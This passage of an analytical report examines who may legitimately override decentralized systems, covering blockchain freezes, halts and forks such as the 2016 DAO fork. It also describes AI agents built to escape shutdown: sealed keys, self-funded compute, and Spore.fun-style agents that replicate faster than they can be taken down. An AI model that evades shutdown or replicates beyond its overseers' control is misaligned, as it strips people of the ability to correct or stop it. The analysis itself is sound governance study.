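# Who has legitimate authority to override an autonomous agent system in a crisis

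## Systems with nobody in charge, and what it means to override one

An autonomous agent system is a set of AI programs that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools, accounts and sometimes money, without a person approving each step. Overriding such a system means stopping, changing or reversing what it would have done under its own rules. Most systems have a designated overseer, a person or body given the power to override the system before any crisis began. This is usually the company whose servers run the programs. A few systems have no overseer, either because their builders deliberately left one out or because control is split among parties who cannot act alone.

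The people who run blockchains have dealt with this problem the longest. A blockchain is a shared record, usually of who owns what, that many computers keep in identical copies with nobody in charge. Since 2010, the software of several blockchains has gone wrong, and someone has stepped in without a clear mandate. Some AI agents now run on the same infrastructure.

### How a blockchain reaches agreement

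A user makes a payment by signing it with a private key, a long secret number that works like a signature nobody else can copy, and sending it to the network. Validators, the operators whose computers check transactions and add them to the blockchain, gather waiting payments into batches called blocks. On Bitcoin, where validators are called miners, the first miner to solve a computing puzzle gets to add the next block. On Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain, the software picks a validator at random, with better odds for those who have deposited more coins as a guarantee of good conduct.

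Every other computer on the network then checks that the new block follows the rules, which require valid signatures and forbid spending the same coin twice. If the block passes, each computer adds it to its own copy of the chain. Each block also contains a digital fingerprint of the block before it, so altering an old payment breaks the match with every later block.

An operator who tampers with the record changes only one copy, which everyone else's software ignores. Developers can publish new software but cannot install it on other people's machines. Control is also limited over smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain that hold and move money automatically. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, point out that even the person who deployed a smart contract cannot change or end it unless they wrote that power into it at the start.

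All of this protects against one operator acting alone, but validators have much more power when they act together. On many chains where validators vote on each block, those holding a little over a third of the deposited coins can halt the chain by withholding their votes. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) write in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that blockchains resist censorship "in principle", but that many projects are "decentralized in name only".

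### What an override does to a blockchain

The mildest intervention is a freeze, which blocks particular accounts or assets while the rest of the system keeps running. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, cite a scan of 166 blockchain networks that found working freeze functions in 16 and another 19 that could add one with small changes. Funds can still escape a freeze. In November 2025 Sonic Labs, the company behind the Sonic blockchain, froze a suspected thief's addresses within two hours, but 78.5% of the money got away. The freeze stopped direct transfers, but the thief could still sign permissions that let an unfrozen address move the funds.

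Halting a blockchain stops it for everyone who uses it. In October 2022, an attacker exploited BNB Chain's bridge (a program that moves assets from one blockchain to another) in a $570 million incident. The validators agreed to stop producing blocks, which limited the theft but also suspended the business of users who had nothing to do with it.

A rollback restarts a blockchain from an earlier point. This erases a theft, but also every honest payment made since, including payments for goods already shipped, so operators look for alternatives. After an attacker created counterfeit tokens on the Flow blockchain in December 2025, its validators halted the network and then restricted 1,060 addresses, under 0.01% of all accounts, leaving the history of legitimate transactions intact.

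A hard fork changes the blockchain's rules, and takes effect only for those who install the new software. The new rules can contain almost anything, including an instruction that takes coins out of a thief's account. Gnosis Chain used a hard fork in December 2025 to recover $9.4 million that an earlier freeze had trapped. But nobody can force an operator to install the update. If some users refuse, there can be a chain split, in which two versions of the blockchain continue with the same history up to the fork and different histories after it. Anyone who held coins before the split then holds them on both versions, at whatever price buyers will pay for each. Ethereum split this way in 2016.

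### How an AI agent comes to have no overseer

An ordinary AI agent is easy to stop because someone pays for its computing and holds its passwords. Builders who want an agent that no human can secretly steer have to remove both dependencies.

A trusted execution environment is an area of a computer chip that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. If an agent's software generates its private keys there and never lets them out, only the agent can sign its payments or log in to its accounts. The chip can also issue a certificate that proves to outsiders which program is running. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes an experiment with such an agent, TEE_HEE, which had its own account on the social network X. Its makers could not read its credentials for the first seven days, after which the system released them. Sealed keys protect an agent from impersonation and tampering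 but not from shutdown, and TEE_HEE's makers could have switched off the one machine that ran it at any time.

To run with nobody in charge, an agent needs computing that no single company controls and a way to pay for it. Thousands of independent owners now rent out processors for cryptocurrency through online markets. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) notes that some services sell the use of AI models without requiring the buyer to open an account. An agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet can buy directly from these sellers. If one host drops the agent, it can move to another.

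At that point many people help keep the agent running, but none of them is in charge. Hu and Rong point out that the firms that own the cables do not inspect the traffic, the person renting out a processor cannot see into its sealed area, and the chip's manufacturer cannot reach that area remotely. Each supplier has a fair reason to say that the agent is someone else's responsibility. Hu and Rong go too far when they argue that a blockchain validator cannot single out particular programs without breaking the rules, since the freezes show that validators have singled out particular accounts several times. Their narrower claim, that no single party can end such an agent, is more convincing.

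An agent can also lose an overseer it once had. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) lists three ways this can happen: the owner dies, the owner loses the keys, or the owner is a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) whose members gradually leave. A DAO keeps its money and rules in software and is steered by votes of token holders. The paper is speculative design, built around an invented technical standard dated 2035, but the observation behind it is sound. Nothing on a blockchain shows whether a wallet's owner is dead or just inactive, so an agent with money left would keep running.

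### Self-sovereign agents and the case of Spore.fun

An AI agent is usually called self-sovereign if it holds its own keys and pays for its own computing, so that nobody, including its maker, can readily stop it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most exact definition, which requires four properties. The agent must work without real-time human oversight, and it must earn and spend enough to keep itself going without a fixed sponsor. It must also be able to copy or move itself between hosts, so that no single party can easily shut it down, and to change its own methods when conditions change.

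They arrange these properties as a ladder of four levels:

- At level 1 a human sponsor pays for everything, and can end the agent by cutting off its access.
- At level 2 the agent breaks even. In their notation E[R] ≥ C, where R is its revenue over some period and C is what it spends in that period on running the model, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts.
- At level 3 it starts new copies of itself faster than others can take them down.
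- At level 4 it also rewrites its own strategies and code.

For overrides, the step from level 2 to level 3 matters most. A level 2 agent runs on a particular host, which can switch it off no matter how much money the agent has. At level 3, shutting down one copy accomplishes very little.

Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network launched on December 25, 2024, is the best-documented attempt to build something like this. Hu and Rong followed it for four months in *Spore in the Wild* (2025). Each agent was a language-model program running on sealed chips rented out through Phala's network. At launch, it issued its own cryptocurrency token, promoted the token on X, and paid its rent from the proceeds. If the token reached a total value of $500,000, the agent could reproduce. The software then copied the agent's settings with random changes and launched a child with its own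 token. An agent that did not reach the target by a deadline, for instance within 14 days, was programmed to delete itself. The second generation had two members, the third six, the fourth four and the fifth one. By May 18, 2025, only the original agent was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

Published accounts conflict on whether anyone could have stopped the system. The 2025 case study mentions a "kill switch" that let the developers terminate any agent at will. *Sovereign Agents*, written a year later by the same two researchers, states that even the original developers cannot terminate the agents once deployed. The case study deserves more weight on this point because it draws on interviews with the core developers. It also records that the developers rewrote the launch procedure when automated traders began buying up each new agent's tokens, even though the system's rules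 left humans only able to watch. X also had power over the agents, because it could suspend their accounts and cut them off from the buyers who funded them.

Spore.fun reached level 2 of the ladder only while speculators were interested. It had a form of reproduction, a level 3 feature, but little of the independence that level 3 implies. Qu and colleagues, writing in April 2026, accept that no full self-sovereign agent exists yet. Part of their evidence is a 2025 test in which the best agents completed 2.5% of real freelance projects, but that figure is too old to rely on now.

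More recent signs are mixed. In June, Masumori (2026) reported in *OpenLife* that an experiment with autonomous agents had earned its first outside income. An AI agent that blogs as samiopenlife reported in *79 days 2370 spent 50 earned* that it had spent $2,370 and earned $50, missing the break-even condition by a factor of nearly fifty. These are one agent's own figures and shouldn't be generalized. COAI Research's *Position* discusses a newer open-source agent, Automaton, which its makers at Conway Research describe as self-improving and self-replicating, and which they say ceases to exist if it cannot pay. So agents whose overseers are scattered, uncertain or in dispute are already running, while an agent that nobody can stop remains a prospect.

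### Power, legality and legitimacy

The argument over the kill switch concerns who *can* act, which people often confuse with who is legally allowed to act and who is rightfully entitled to. In a well-run machine, all three questions have the same answer. *Killswitch Protocols*, by Alston, Killian and David, describes the first kill switch on a nuclear reactor as a man with an ax, ready to cut a rope and drop a control rod into the core. He had the means and the instructions to act, and everyone nearby had good reason to want him there.

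In systems without an overseer, power, legal right and legitimacy do not necessarily go together. A thief with stolen administrator keys has the power to pause a system but no right of any kind to do so. An heir with a court order may be the lawful owner of a dead relative's agent but have no way to access it. Circle, the company that issues the digital dollar USDC, has both power and legal cover, since it can freeze the coins at any address and its terms of service reserve the right to do so. Yet Elem and Talmon observe that this power troubles users who had treated the coin as neutral money.

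Legitimacy is missing in Circle's case. A power is legitimate when those subject to it accept it, or have good reason to accept it, as rightful. Hu and Rong find a similar distinction in the work of the political scientist Stephen Krasner, who separates authority, a mutually recognized right to act, from control, which someone can exercise by force or technical means without any recognition. When they call an agent "sovereign", they mean only that nobody has unilateral control over it, which leaves open whether anybody should.

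The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit listed the blockchain VeChain among networks with "hidden freezing capabilities". VeChain replied that its validators do enforce a blocklist, but that its community had authorized the list by vote in December 2019, after a theft. Both sides accepted that the accounts could be blocked, but they disagreed about where the permission came from and whether that made the freeze something other than a back door.

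Legitimacy is hard to measure, partly because the definition covers both whether people accept a power and whether they have good reason to. People sometimes accept a power without good reason, or reject one they should welcome. Elem and Talmon tried to measure acceptance by using software to score the emotional tone of 271 online posts about emergency interventions. The average was +0.028 on a scale from −1 to +1, which they interpreted as a tendency to accept. A score that close to zero is hard to distinguish from indifference, and tone scores don't measure whether the people posting had good reasons.

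### A grid of override powers

Elem and Talmon also classify overrides by how much of the system they affect and who can trigger them, which is more useful than the sentiment score. Scope has five levels, from the whole network down to single accounts. An override can be triggered in three ways: by holders of special keys, by a delegated body with bounded emergency powers, or by a collective decision. The collective decision is often a token-weighted vote, in which each person's voting power is proportional to the tokens they hold.

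| Scope | Key holders | Delegated body | Collective vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network (the whole blockchain) | A few key holders halt the chain | A council coordinates a halt | The community adopts a hard fork |
| Asset (one token, wherever people hold it) | The issuer freezes or destroys tokens | A board stops the token from leaving the chain | Holders vote to change the token's rules |
| Protocol (one application) | An administrator pauses the application | A security council pauses it | A DAO votes to shut it down |
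| Module (one function of an application) | An administrator turns off withdrawals | Appointed guardians suspend one market | Holders vote to disable the function |
| Account (named addresses) | The issuer blacklists an address | A council quarantines addresses | A vote authorizes the return of stolen funds |

A theft on the Sui blockchain shows how the response to one crisis can move across the grid. In May 2025 an attacker took about $220 million from Cetus, an application on Sui. Validators refused to process transactions from two of the attacker's addresses, which froze $162 million. Elem and Talmon place the freeze in the account row, under delegated body. Cetus then asked for a vote on a software upgrade that would take the frozen money back. The Sui Foundation abstained to stay neutral, 90.9% of the stake voted yes, and the money went to an account that needed four of six signatures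 to spend it. The recovery stayed in the account row, but the authority shifted from a delegated body to a collective vote.

Few overrides are decided by collective vote. Of the 52 interventions that Elem and Talmon checked in detail, key holders carried out 38, delegated bodies nine, and collective votes decided five. Involving more people takes longer. Alston and colleagues also stress that the more people have a say over a kill switch, the more openings there are for someone hostile to take control of it.

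The grid is least reliable for classifying actions by validators. Elem and Talmon counted the BNB Chain validators' halt of their network as an act of key holders, the Sui validators' freeze as an act of a delegated body, and VeChain's blocklist, which validators also enforce, as a collective decision. Each choice may be justified, but the grid has no column for validators who act on their own initiative. It also has no column for courts, whose pressure Elem and Talmon treat as outside their model.

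Disputes over who has legitimate authority tend to produce five answers. Some people say the community as a whole has it, because a system belongs to its users and their broad agreement can set its rules aside. Others say nobody has it, and that rules everyone accepted on joining should run as written even when the result is painful. A more practical view is that the operators have it, because they run the machines and any other decision would need their cooperation anyway. Many projects have given a small council limited emergency powers in advance and hold it accountable for how it uses them. Still others say courts and governments have authority, because public law binds the people who build, run and profit from a system, whatever its software makes possible.

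## The community as a whole: The DAO and the Ethereum fork of 2016

The argument for leaving overrides to the community is that users bear the consequences when a blockchain loses money or changes its rules, so they should make the decision. They can argue in public, hold a vote and choose which software to run. A user who disagrees with the majority can keep running the old version.

Vitalik Buterin, who invented Ethereum, set out the general theory behind this in a 2017 essay in *Proof of Stake*. He describes governance as a set of layers. The bottom layer is each person's ability to run any software they like, and it always prevails. The layers above it consist of votes, developers' announcements and other signals, which Buterin compares to green and red flags. People follow the flags because they expect everyone else to, and a currency is of little use to someone who switches to it alone.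 On this account, no founder or vote can force a change on anyone, though either can help people coordinate.

Buterin was writing eighteen months after a crisis that had put the idea to the test.

### The DAO and its flaw

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. Investors sent in ether, Ethereum's coin, and received tokens that let them vote on which projects to finance. A small company called Slock.it led the development, but no one, including Slock.it, could edit the contract once it was live. DuPont, in *Experiments in Algorithmic Governance*, estimates that 10,000 to 20,000 people put in almost 12 million ether by May 28, 2016. That was about 14% of all ether in existence.

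The flaw was in the feature that let investors leave. Token holders who disliked the majority's choices could "split" from the fund and take their share into a smaller copy, called a child DAO. The contract paid out the share before it reduced the leaver's balance, so an attacker could make the payout trigger the split again before the first one had finished, and collect the same share over and over. *The DAO hack* (Junion, 2021) compares this to a cash machine that updates the balance only after handing over the money.

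Slock.it knew about the bug and had written a fix, while assuring investors that no funds were at risk. But The DAO had no designated overseer who could install it. According to DuPont's timeline, token holders had to approve the upgrade in a vote after a proposed two-week review. Someone began draining the fund on June 17, before that process was finished. The attacker moved 3,689,577 ether, then worth about $50 million, into a child DAO before the transactions stopped working.

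The contract's waiting periods then kept the attacker from withdrawing the money immediately. Nobody could withdraw ether from a new child DAO for 27 days, and by Junion's count the attacker needed another two weeks after that to send it to an outside account. This gave Ethereum's users about six weeks to respond, whereas most blockchain thefts leave minutes or hours. Without that time, the community could not have made a collective decision.

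### The first hours

A few dozen people handled the first day, mostly in private chats. The journalist Laura Shin reconstructs the conversations in *Will ETH Survive?*, an excerpt from her book. Buterin, Slock.it's engineers and staff of the Ethereum Foundation, which funds much of Ethereum's development, joined a group with the operators of the main exchanges. George Hallam, who worked on Ethereum's communications, asked every exchange to pause trading in ether so that the attacker could not sell.

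The exchanges were reluctant. Philip Potter of Bitfinex replied that the problem was with The DAO and not with ether. Tristan D'Agosta of Poloniex thought that doubts about the blockchain's reliability would frighten the market more than the theft would. According to DuPont, the major exchanges eventually gave in. Hallam and the others could only ask the exchanges, which had the power to stop their customers from selling and gave them no say in the decision.

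Buterin made the first public proposal that same day in *Critical Update Re: DAO Vulnerability* (2016). He outlined a freeze that would stop ether from leaving The DAO or its copies, and asked miners to be ready to run the software "if they agree". He had no power to order them to run it, but he was influential. He was also not neutral, because he was one of the twelve "curators" whose names had given The DAO credibility.

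### The volunteers and the failed freeze

About 70% of the fund was still in the flawed contract, where anyone could take it. Alex Van de Sande, a designer at the Ethereum Foundation, formed a group of volunteers who called themselves Robin Hood. They planned to drain the remaining ether with the attacker's method and give it back later.

By Junion's account, this nearly failed. A new split required a seven-day wait, so the group had to join one that was already about to open. Van de Sande's internet connection failed half an hour before the first chance closed. Four days after the original attack, other people began draining the fund, and the volunteers joined a different split. Whoever held more tokens could drain the fund faster. Large investors donated six million tokens, which let the group outpace its rivals and secure 7.2 million ether.

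Nobody had authorized the rescue. The donors could consent for their own tokens but not for the thousands of other investors whose money the group took. Fortune (2016) described the rescue as, in essence, stealing the money back when no authority could simply return it. The volunteers differed from the attacker in promising to give the money back, a promise the investors had no way to enforce at that point.

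Developers meanwhile prepared the freeze as a soft fork, a tightening of the rules that takes effect once most miners adopt it, even if other users don't update their software. In *DAO Wars*, Szilágyi (2016) presented the new software as a way to give the community a voice, but in practice only miners could vote. They could vote yes by lowering the limit on how much computation fits in a block from 4.7 million units to 4 million or less by block 1,800,000. Doing nothing counted as a no. Szilágyi told everyone else that the update had "little relevance" for them, since their software would follow whichever chain most miners built.

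On June 28, two days before the deadline, Hacking Distributed (2016) described a flaw in the plan that the Cornell computer scientist Emin Gün Sirer had found with two students. Ethereum normally charges a fee for every step of computation, even if a transaction fails. Under the freeze, miners would have to throw out any transaction that moved The DAO's money, and would collect no fee for it. An attacker could write a transaction that ran a long, pointless calculation and touched The DAO only in its last line. Miners would have to run the whole calculation before they found out that the transaction was forbidden. The attacker could keep them busy with such transactions without paying a fee, and leave the blockchain mostly empty. *Security Alert* (Lange, 2016), the Foundation's warning the same day, rated both the likelihood and the severity of an attack as high, and the community dropped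 the freeze.

Buterin and Sirer both saw some good in this. In IBTimes' *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin*, Buterin said that hard forks are "more democratic" because the entire community has to take part, not just a few miners. They had a point, since ordinary users could not have refused the freeze but could each refuse a hard fork by running different software.

### The coin vote and the hard fork

The remaining choices were a hard fork or doing nothing. Hacking Distributed estimated that doing nothing would cost The DAO's investors between 30% and 100% of their money. Several people, including the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd, demanded a vote.

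On July 15, Wilcke announced for the Foundation in *To fork or not to fork* (2016) that no single entity, including the Foundation, could decide whether to fork. A website called Carbonvote would poll ether holders, with one vote per ether, and the result would set the default in Geth, the Foundation's version of the Ethereum software. Users could still choose the other setting. Junion reports that 87% of the vote was in favor, and Buterin's essay puts turnout at 4.5%.

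The hard fork took effect on July 20, 2016, at block 1,920,000. It moved about 12 million ether from the attacker's child DAO and the volunteers' into a new contract whose only purpose was to exchange DAO tokens for ether, at a rate of 100 tokens to one ether. In *Hard Fork Completed* (2016), Buterin reported that roughly 85% of miners were working on the new version and that investors had already received 4.5 million ether.

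The fork erased nothing from Ethereum's record, though Fortune and many later accounts call it a rollback. The attacker's transactions are still there, followed by a one-time change to account balances, which Ethereum's normal rules would have forbidden. Unrelated payments made in the five weeks between the theft and the fork remained valid.

The refund also left a small group in control of other people's money for a decade. Some investors had paid more than the standard price for their tokens, and others had sent tokens to the wrong address, so the simple exchange could not repay everyone in full. DL News' *TheDAO returns with $220m to fund Ethereum security* describes how the group, which included the rescue volunteer Griff Green, took control of the ether that was hard to claim. A 2016 blog post had promised that whatever was left after January 2017 would go to smart contract security.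 In January 2026, with about 75,000 ether left, worth more than $220 million, the group said it would keep that promise. Unchained's *TheDAO to Become New $220 Million Ethereum Security Fund* (2026) reports that 69,420 of the ether will be deposited to earn a return for security projects, and that Green still hears from people making claims.

### How much consent the vote shows

If 87% of a 4.5% turnout voted yes, the holders of about 3.9% of all ether actively supported the fork. The DAO had taken in 14% of all ether. The vote could equally reflect strong general support or a push by some of those owed a refund, since they were free to vote with their other coins. Buterin accepts that low turnout makes a vote look less legitimate and lets a small holder change the result.

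Other features of the vote also count against it:

- Wilcke set the count for block 1,894,000, which at Ethereum's pace that summer was about four days before the fork. Holders who first heard of the vote from the Foundation's announcement had roughly a day to take part.
- Carbonvote ignored coins held at known exchange addresses. This stopped exchanges from voting with their customers' money, but it also shut out the customers unless they withdrew their coins in time.
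- Voters could only say yes or no. In June, on a special edition of the *Let's Talk Bitcoin* show covered in IBTimes' *Legal experts examine the DAO attack and Ethereum fork*, Taylor Gerring, another of The DAO's curators, had put the number of proposals at about four or five.
- Votes of this kind are easy to buy. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) presented a working attack on Carbonvote itself, although there is no sign that anyone used one in 2016.

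The usual defense is that the vote only advised people, who then made the real decision when they chose their software. Buterin's essay argues that after an advisory vote, a minority that wants to rebel will "simply not download the update". But in July 2016 he told people who wanted to stay on the old chain to install the update too, and to start it with a special option, `--oppose-dao-fork`. Anyone who updated without thinking about the matter joined the fork. A miner's silence had counted as a vote against intervening in June, but because of a vote by a small fraction of holders in July, updating without choosing an option counted as support.

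The figure of 85% of miners is better evidence, because miners risked their income on the choice, but many of them were trying to predict the winner. Ethpool, a mining pool whose members combine their computing power, held its own poll, and 65% of the votes went against the fork. The poll is a poor guide to opinion, since someone apparently rented mining machines at the last minute to vote no. Ethpool joined the fork despite the result because the other large pools were doing so and its members would probably have earned nothing on the losing chain. This reasoning is what Buterin's theory of flags would predict. When people mostly follow what they expect others to do, wide adoption shows that they coordinated successfully but is much weaker evidence that they approved.

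Some critics objected to a majority having the power to take people's property at all, so higher turnout would not have satisfied them. IBTimes quotes the Bitcoin educator Andreas Antonopoulos, who hosted the *Let's Talk Bitcoin* discussion, calling the plan asset forfeiture by majority vote. Van de Sande, who had led the rescue, had opposed a hard fork at first and later declined to take a side. He worried about a world in which "a very wealthy minority, or a very angry majority" could take people's property.

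Opinion among Ethereum's users may not have been stable, either. About three years later, The Defiant reported on an online poll that asked how much ether would have to be at stake to justify another fork like the one for The DAO. Of almost 14,600 respondents, 63% said intervention is never acceptable. The respondents were self-selected and had no money at stake, so the poll can't show that the majority of 2016 had changed its mind. But it suggests that the community had not settled on a general rule allowing it to override the system whenever enough people agree.

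### What the debate looked like from inside

To study how the community discussed the crisis, DuPont collected 73 documents, mostly discussions on Ethereum's Reddit forum from June and July 2016, and sorted their arguments by theme. One camp held that The DAO's code was its law and that the attacker had merely used it. Another regarded the fork as sensible, flexible government, and one of its members wrote that a decentralized system need not be "powerless against attackers". Others complained about who was in charge, and several users compared the fork to the 2008 bank bailouts and joked about decentralized systems with a central authority to rescue them.

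DuPont largely sides with the last group, and concludes that the fork came out of "a hurried private discussion among known individuals". That is a fair description of the first day, but it fits the following month less well. DuPont's own history describes Buterin debating the options in public throughout that month, and the only source DuPont cites for the private discussion is a leaked chat log. People did debate the fork openly, though they had very unequal influence.

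Accounts also differ on how Ethereum's leaders used that influence. Buterin told IBTimes that the Foundation had taken no position and that developers wanted to be "neutral stewards". Fortune reported that developers lobbied for the fork, and DuPont writes that it had the political weight of Buterin and the Foundation behind it. These accounts can both be true, because the Foundation formally left the choice to others while some of its best-known members argued for the fork and its programmers decided what the choices would be, how to count the votes and what the default would do. Santos (2018), in *The DAO*, names developers, exchanges, the Foundation and miners as the groups that shaped the outcome, but not ordinary ether holders. *The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology in the Evolution of Humanity* (2025) similarly describes an emergency intervention by a small, influential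 group, which others then ratified by adopting it.

Some people, including the lawyer Gabriel Shapiro, remember the episode more favorably. In The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack*, he said that Ethereum's response had made its community more solid, while other blockchains' responses to comparable tests had divided theirs.

### Leaving as a source of legitimacy

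The right to leave is a stronger basis for the community's authority than the vote, because it does not depend on turnout. *Earl of Etherereums Case* (2016) describes each user as free to follow The DAO's terms to their end or to join the larger group making an exception. Someone who leaves a country or sells their shares in a company gives something up, whereas ether holders kept their coins on both chains and could ignore whichever chain they disliked.

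Dissenters who stayed on the old chain, soon called Ethereum Classic, still faced disadvantages. The chain kept its history but lost most of its users. Junion writes that its coin started trading at about $2, whereas IBTimes had valued ether at around $12 in June. Programs and businesses built on Ethereum mostly moved with the majority, so dissenters kept their coins but lost much of what they could use them for. The two chains also shared the same accounts and transaction format, so a payment signed on one was valid on the other. A stranger could copy it across and make the sender pay twice, once in each currency. Buterin warned those who stayed behind to take precautions, which was realistic advice for programmers but much less so for everyone else.

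People who kept their ether at an exchange could not leave on their own because they did not hold the keys. The exchange chose which chain to recognize and whether to hand over the second set of coins.

Exchanges also determined whether dissenters would have a viable chain to use. Miners on the old chain were paying for electricity to earn a coin that at first had no market. Poloniex, whose D'Agosta had argued against a rollback on the first day, listed the coin soon after the fork. Miners could now sell what they earned, and the old chain survived as a working currency. DuPont attributes its survival to vague idealism and "a dogged interest in financial returns". Without at least one exchange willing to list the coin, the dissenters would have had a legal and technical right to a chain that almost nobody could afford to maintain. Poloniex listed it as a business decision, and no user of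 either chain had appointed Poloniex to make that decision.

The same exchange, a private company, soon overrode the volunteers. The Robin Hood group, which nobody had elected, still controlled investors' rescued money on Ethereum Classic, the old chain that dissenters had chosen. The refund had never happened there. According to Junion, two months after the fork the group sent 2.9 million of the old chain's coins to Poloniex to exchange them for ether and try to push down the old coin's price. About 14% went through before Poloniex froze the rest and gave it back. The group then set up a refund on Ethereum Classic for The DAO's investors.

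The right to leave also limited what the override could achieve. The attacker lost everything on the new chain but kept about 3.6 million coins on the old one, worth around $7 million at the first prices. A fork that lets dissenters leave cannot undo a theft on the chain they keep using. Many who stayed on the old chain thought the theft should stand, because they believed The DAO's rules ought to run as written.

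## Nobody: the rules should run as written

The people who stayed on the old chain in 2016 could sympathize with The DAO's investors and still oppose the refund. In its founding declaration that August, Ethereum Classic (2016) admitted that rescuing the investors had at first felt right, but argued that nobody had the authority to do so, however many users agreed. Everyone had bought ether on the same terms, and those terms did not let one group of users take coins out of someone else's account.

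### What Ethereum Classic declared

The Ethereum Foundation had advertised its blockchain as a platform for "applications that run exactly as programmed", without third-party interference. The dissenters took this as a promise and accused the Foundation's leaders of breaking it. They complained that developers had rushed out both the abandoned freeze and the hard fork, and had called the Carbonvote poll unofficial until a day before deciding to fork. They also blamed the developers for doing nothing to stop strangers from copying payments between the two chains.

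In the declaration, the dissenters mainly defended two properties that they thought gave a blockchain its value. The first is immutability, which means only transactions that follow the rules can change the record. If people can also change it by agreement, nobody can be sure of keeping a payment they have received. The second is fungibility, which means every coin is as good as any other. The fork made the attacker's ether worth less than anyone else's because of a moral judgment, and the dissenters asked who could make such judgments for a global community with different laws and beliefs.

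Their code of principles forbids reversing a transaction for any reason. It allows changes to the underlying software only to upgrade it or fix its flaws. That exception is hard to apply because someone has to decide whether a change repairs the software or rescues users' funds. In 2016 the change was clearly a rescue, because the DAO's flaw was in an application and not in Ethereum itself. A later dispute over wallets made by the company Parity showed that a rescue could also take the form of an upgrade.

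Supporters of this position have not softened it since. Burns (2025), who took part in the original decision, calls "code is law" a moral commitment in *Why Ethereum Classic Endures*. Ethereum Classic (2025) states its core principle as "Immutability must be unconditional — or it is meaningless." Taken literally, that principle is too strong. Bank deposits are useful even though a court can occasionally seize one, and most of Ethereum's users and businesses stayed with the chain that had made an exception. The case against exceptions is more convincing as a prediction about what happens after the first one.

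### What one exception leads to

After one rescue, the victims of every later theft or mistake can ask for the same treatment. Elem and Talmon point to a similar worry in constitutional law, where emergency powers tend to outlast the emergency. Israel has repeatedly renewed its general state of emergency since 1948, partly because other legal provisions came to depend on it.

A known override also attracts people who want to control it. A thief can steal the keys, a government can order the holder to use them, and someone who has lost money can sue the holder for failing to act. A developer who cannot change the system can tell all of them so. Elem and Talmon add that even an override nobody ever uses may make a system less valuable to its users.

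Buterin (2020) gave the most developed version of this argument in an essay on what he called credible neutrality. A set of rules is credibly neutral if people can easily see, just by looking at the rules, that they don't favor or disadvantage anyone in particular. "Anyone who mines a block gets 2 ETH" passes the test. "Bob gets 1000 coins" fails, even if Bob has earned them. Buterin recommended four ways to achieve this:

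- Keep particular people and particular outcomes out of the rules.
- Publish the rules and let anyone check that they run correctly.
- Keep the rules simple, since complicated ones leave more room to hide favors.
- Change them rarely, because each change is a new chance to help friends and hurt enemies.

Because neutrality must be easy to see, even an honest override can do damage. People use a shared system partly because they expect others to keep using it. If they can't tell whether an exception was fair, they can't tell whether other users will think it was and stay. Buterin had supported the 2016 refund, but it plainly breaks his first rule, since it named the accounts that would lose money and the people who would receive it.

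### The Parity wallets and EIP-999

Parity Technologies, a British startup, offered wallets that needed several people's signatures to move money. The wallets shared one program, called a library, which had its own address on the Ethereum blockchain. Parity had left the library without an owner. On November 6, 2017, a user known as devops199 became its owner by calling its setup function, then triggered its self-destruct function. Every wallet that depended on the library stopped working.

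Finance Magnates reported that the user wrote "I accidentally killed it" and that the accident froze about 513,774 ether and affected 587 users. Fortune (2017) gave early estimates of a loss between $150 million and $280 million, while Vice reported that Parity's own review put it near the lower figure. The Block's *Ethereum's coming-of-age moment* (2019) notes that 306,000 of the coins belonged to Polkadot, a blockchain project that Parity was building.

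The case for stepping in was stronger than in 2016 in one respect, because there was no thief with a competing claim and restoring the wallets would have taken nothing from anyone.

Parity first proposed changing how self-destruction worked across all of Ethereum, which would have looked like an ordinary upgrade, but this turned out to carry serious security risks. In April 2018 Afri Schoedon, Parity's communications officer, published a narrower plan as Ethereum Improvement Proposal 999 (EIP-999), the standard form for suggesting changes to Ethereum. It would have replaced the deleted library with a corrected copy that had no self-destruct function.

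In CoinDesk's *The New Last-Ditch Effort to Unfreeze a $260 Million Ethereum Fortune*, the Ethereum developer Nick Johnson called this more honest than the original proposal. Johnson favored recovering lost money if the cost was low compared with the sum at stake, the owner was clear and the money was definitely stuck. He thought Parity's case met all three conditions. He predicted that the proposal would fail because so much of the community opposed it.

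Many opponents were more worried about later requests than about this one. In the forum thread *EIP-999*, a critic asked who would pick winners and losers, and how much a company might spend on bribes or social media campaigns to be among the winners. The critic conceded that Parity might be acting in good faith but said nobody could assume the same of others.

The next request came nine days after EIP-999, when Zheng (2018), in *Modify Contract Code*, asked for a similar change to free 4 ether trapped by a bug in example code on Ethereum's own website. Zheng's ownership was provable and the coins could not move, so the claim met two of Johnson's conditions as fully as Parity's did. It failed only the third, because 4 ether hardly justified changing Ethereum. Under Johnson's test, people with large losses could hope for help that people with small ones could not. The request eventually lapsed.

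Others tried to make recovery less arbitrary. A draft in the official collection of Ethereum Improvement Proposals would have given recovery requests a common format and an objective standard. According to the draft, requests to recover frozen funds were "almost never successful", partly because judging them was so subjective. CoinDesk reports that Yoichi Hirai, an editor who managed the proposals, stepped down amid criticism of the recovery efforts.

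Bitcoin Magazine counted 330 votes against EIP-999, 300 in favor and nine neutral in an informal poll. Crowdfund Insider's *Ethereum Votes “No” to Rectifying Junior Developer Error* reported 55% against and 39.4% in favor. The difference is probably due to weighting, since Brave New Coin reported that votes counted in proportion to each voter's funds. Some people called the poll a fraud. Parity said it would not split the chain over the money, and Ethereum's developers never adopted the proposal.

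At ether's price in January 2026, the locked coins would have been worth about $1.5 billion. A newer proposal, *EIP-XXXX*, argues that people wrongly framed the question as whether to bail out Parity. The wallets' owners had not written the library, did not control it and could not have prevented its destruction.

The refusal gives less support to Ethereum Classic's position than it seems to. Ethereum's users had already made one exception, so they were judging a case rather than following a fixed rule. A supporter of community authority could say that the community considered the request and turned it down. But the DAO's investors, who had far more ether at stake, got their money back and Parity's customers did not, the kind of unequal treatment that opponents of case-by-case rescues had warned about.

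### Why Ethereum did not reverse the Bybit theft

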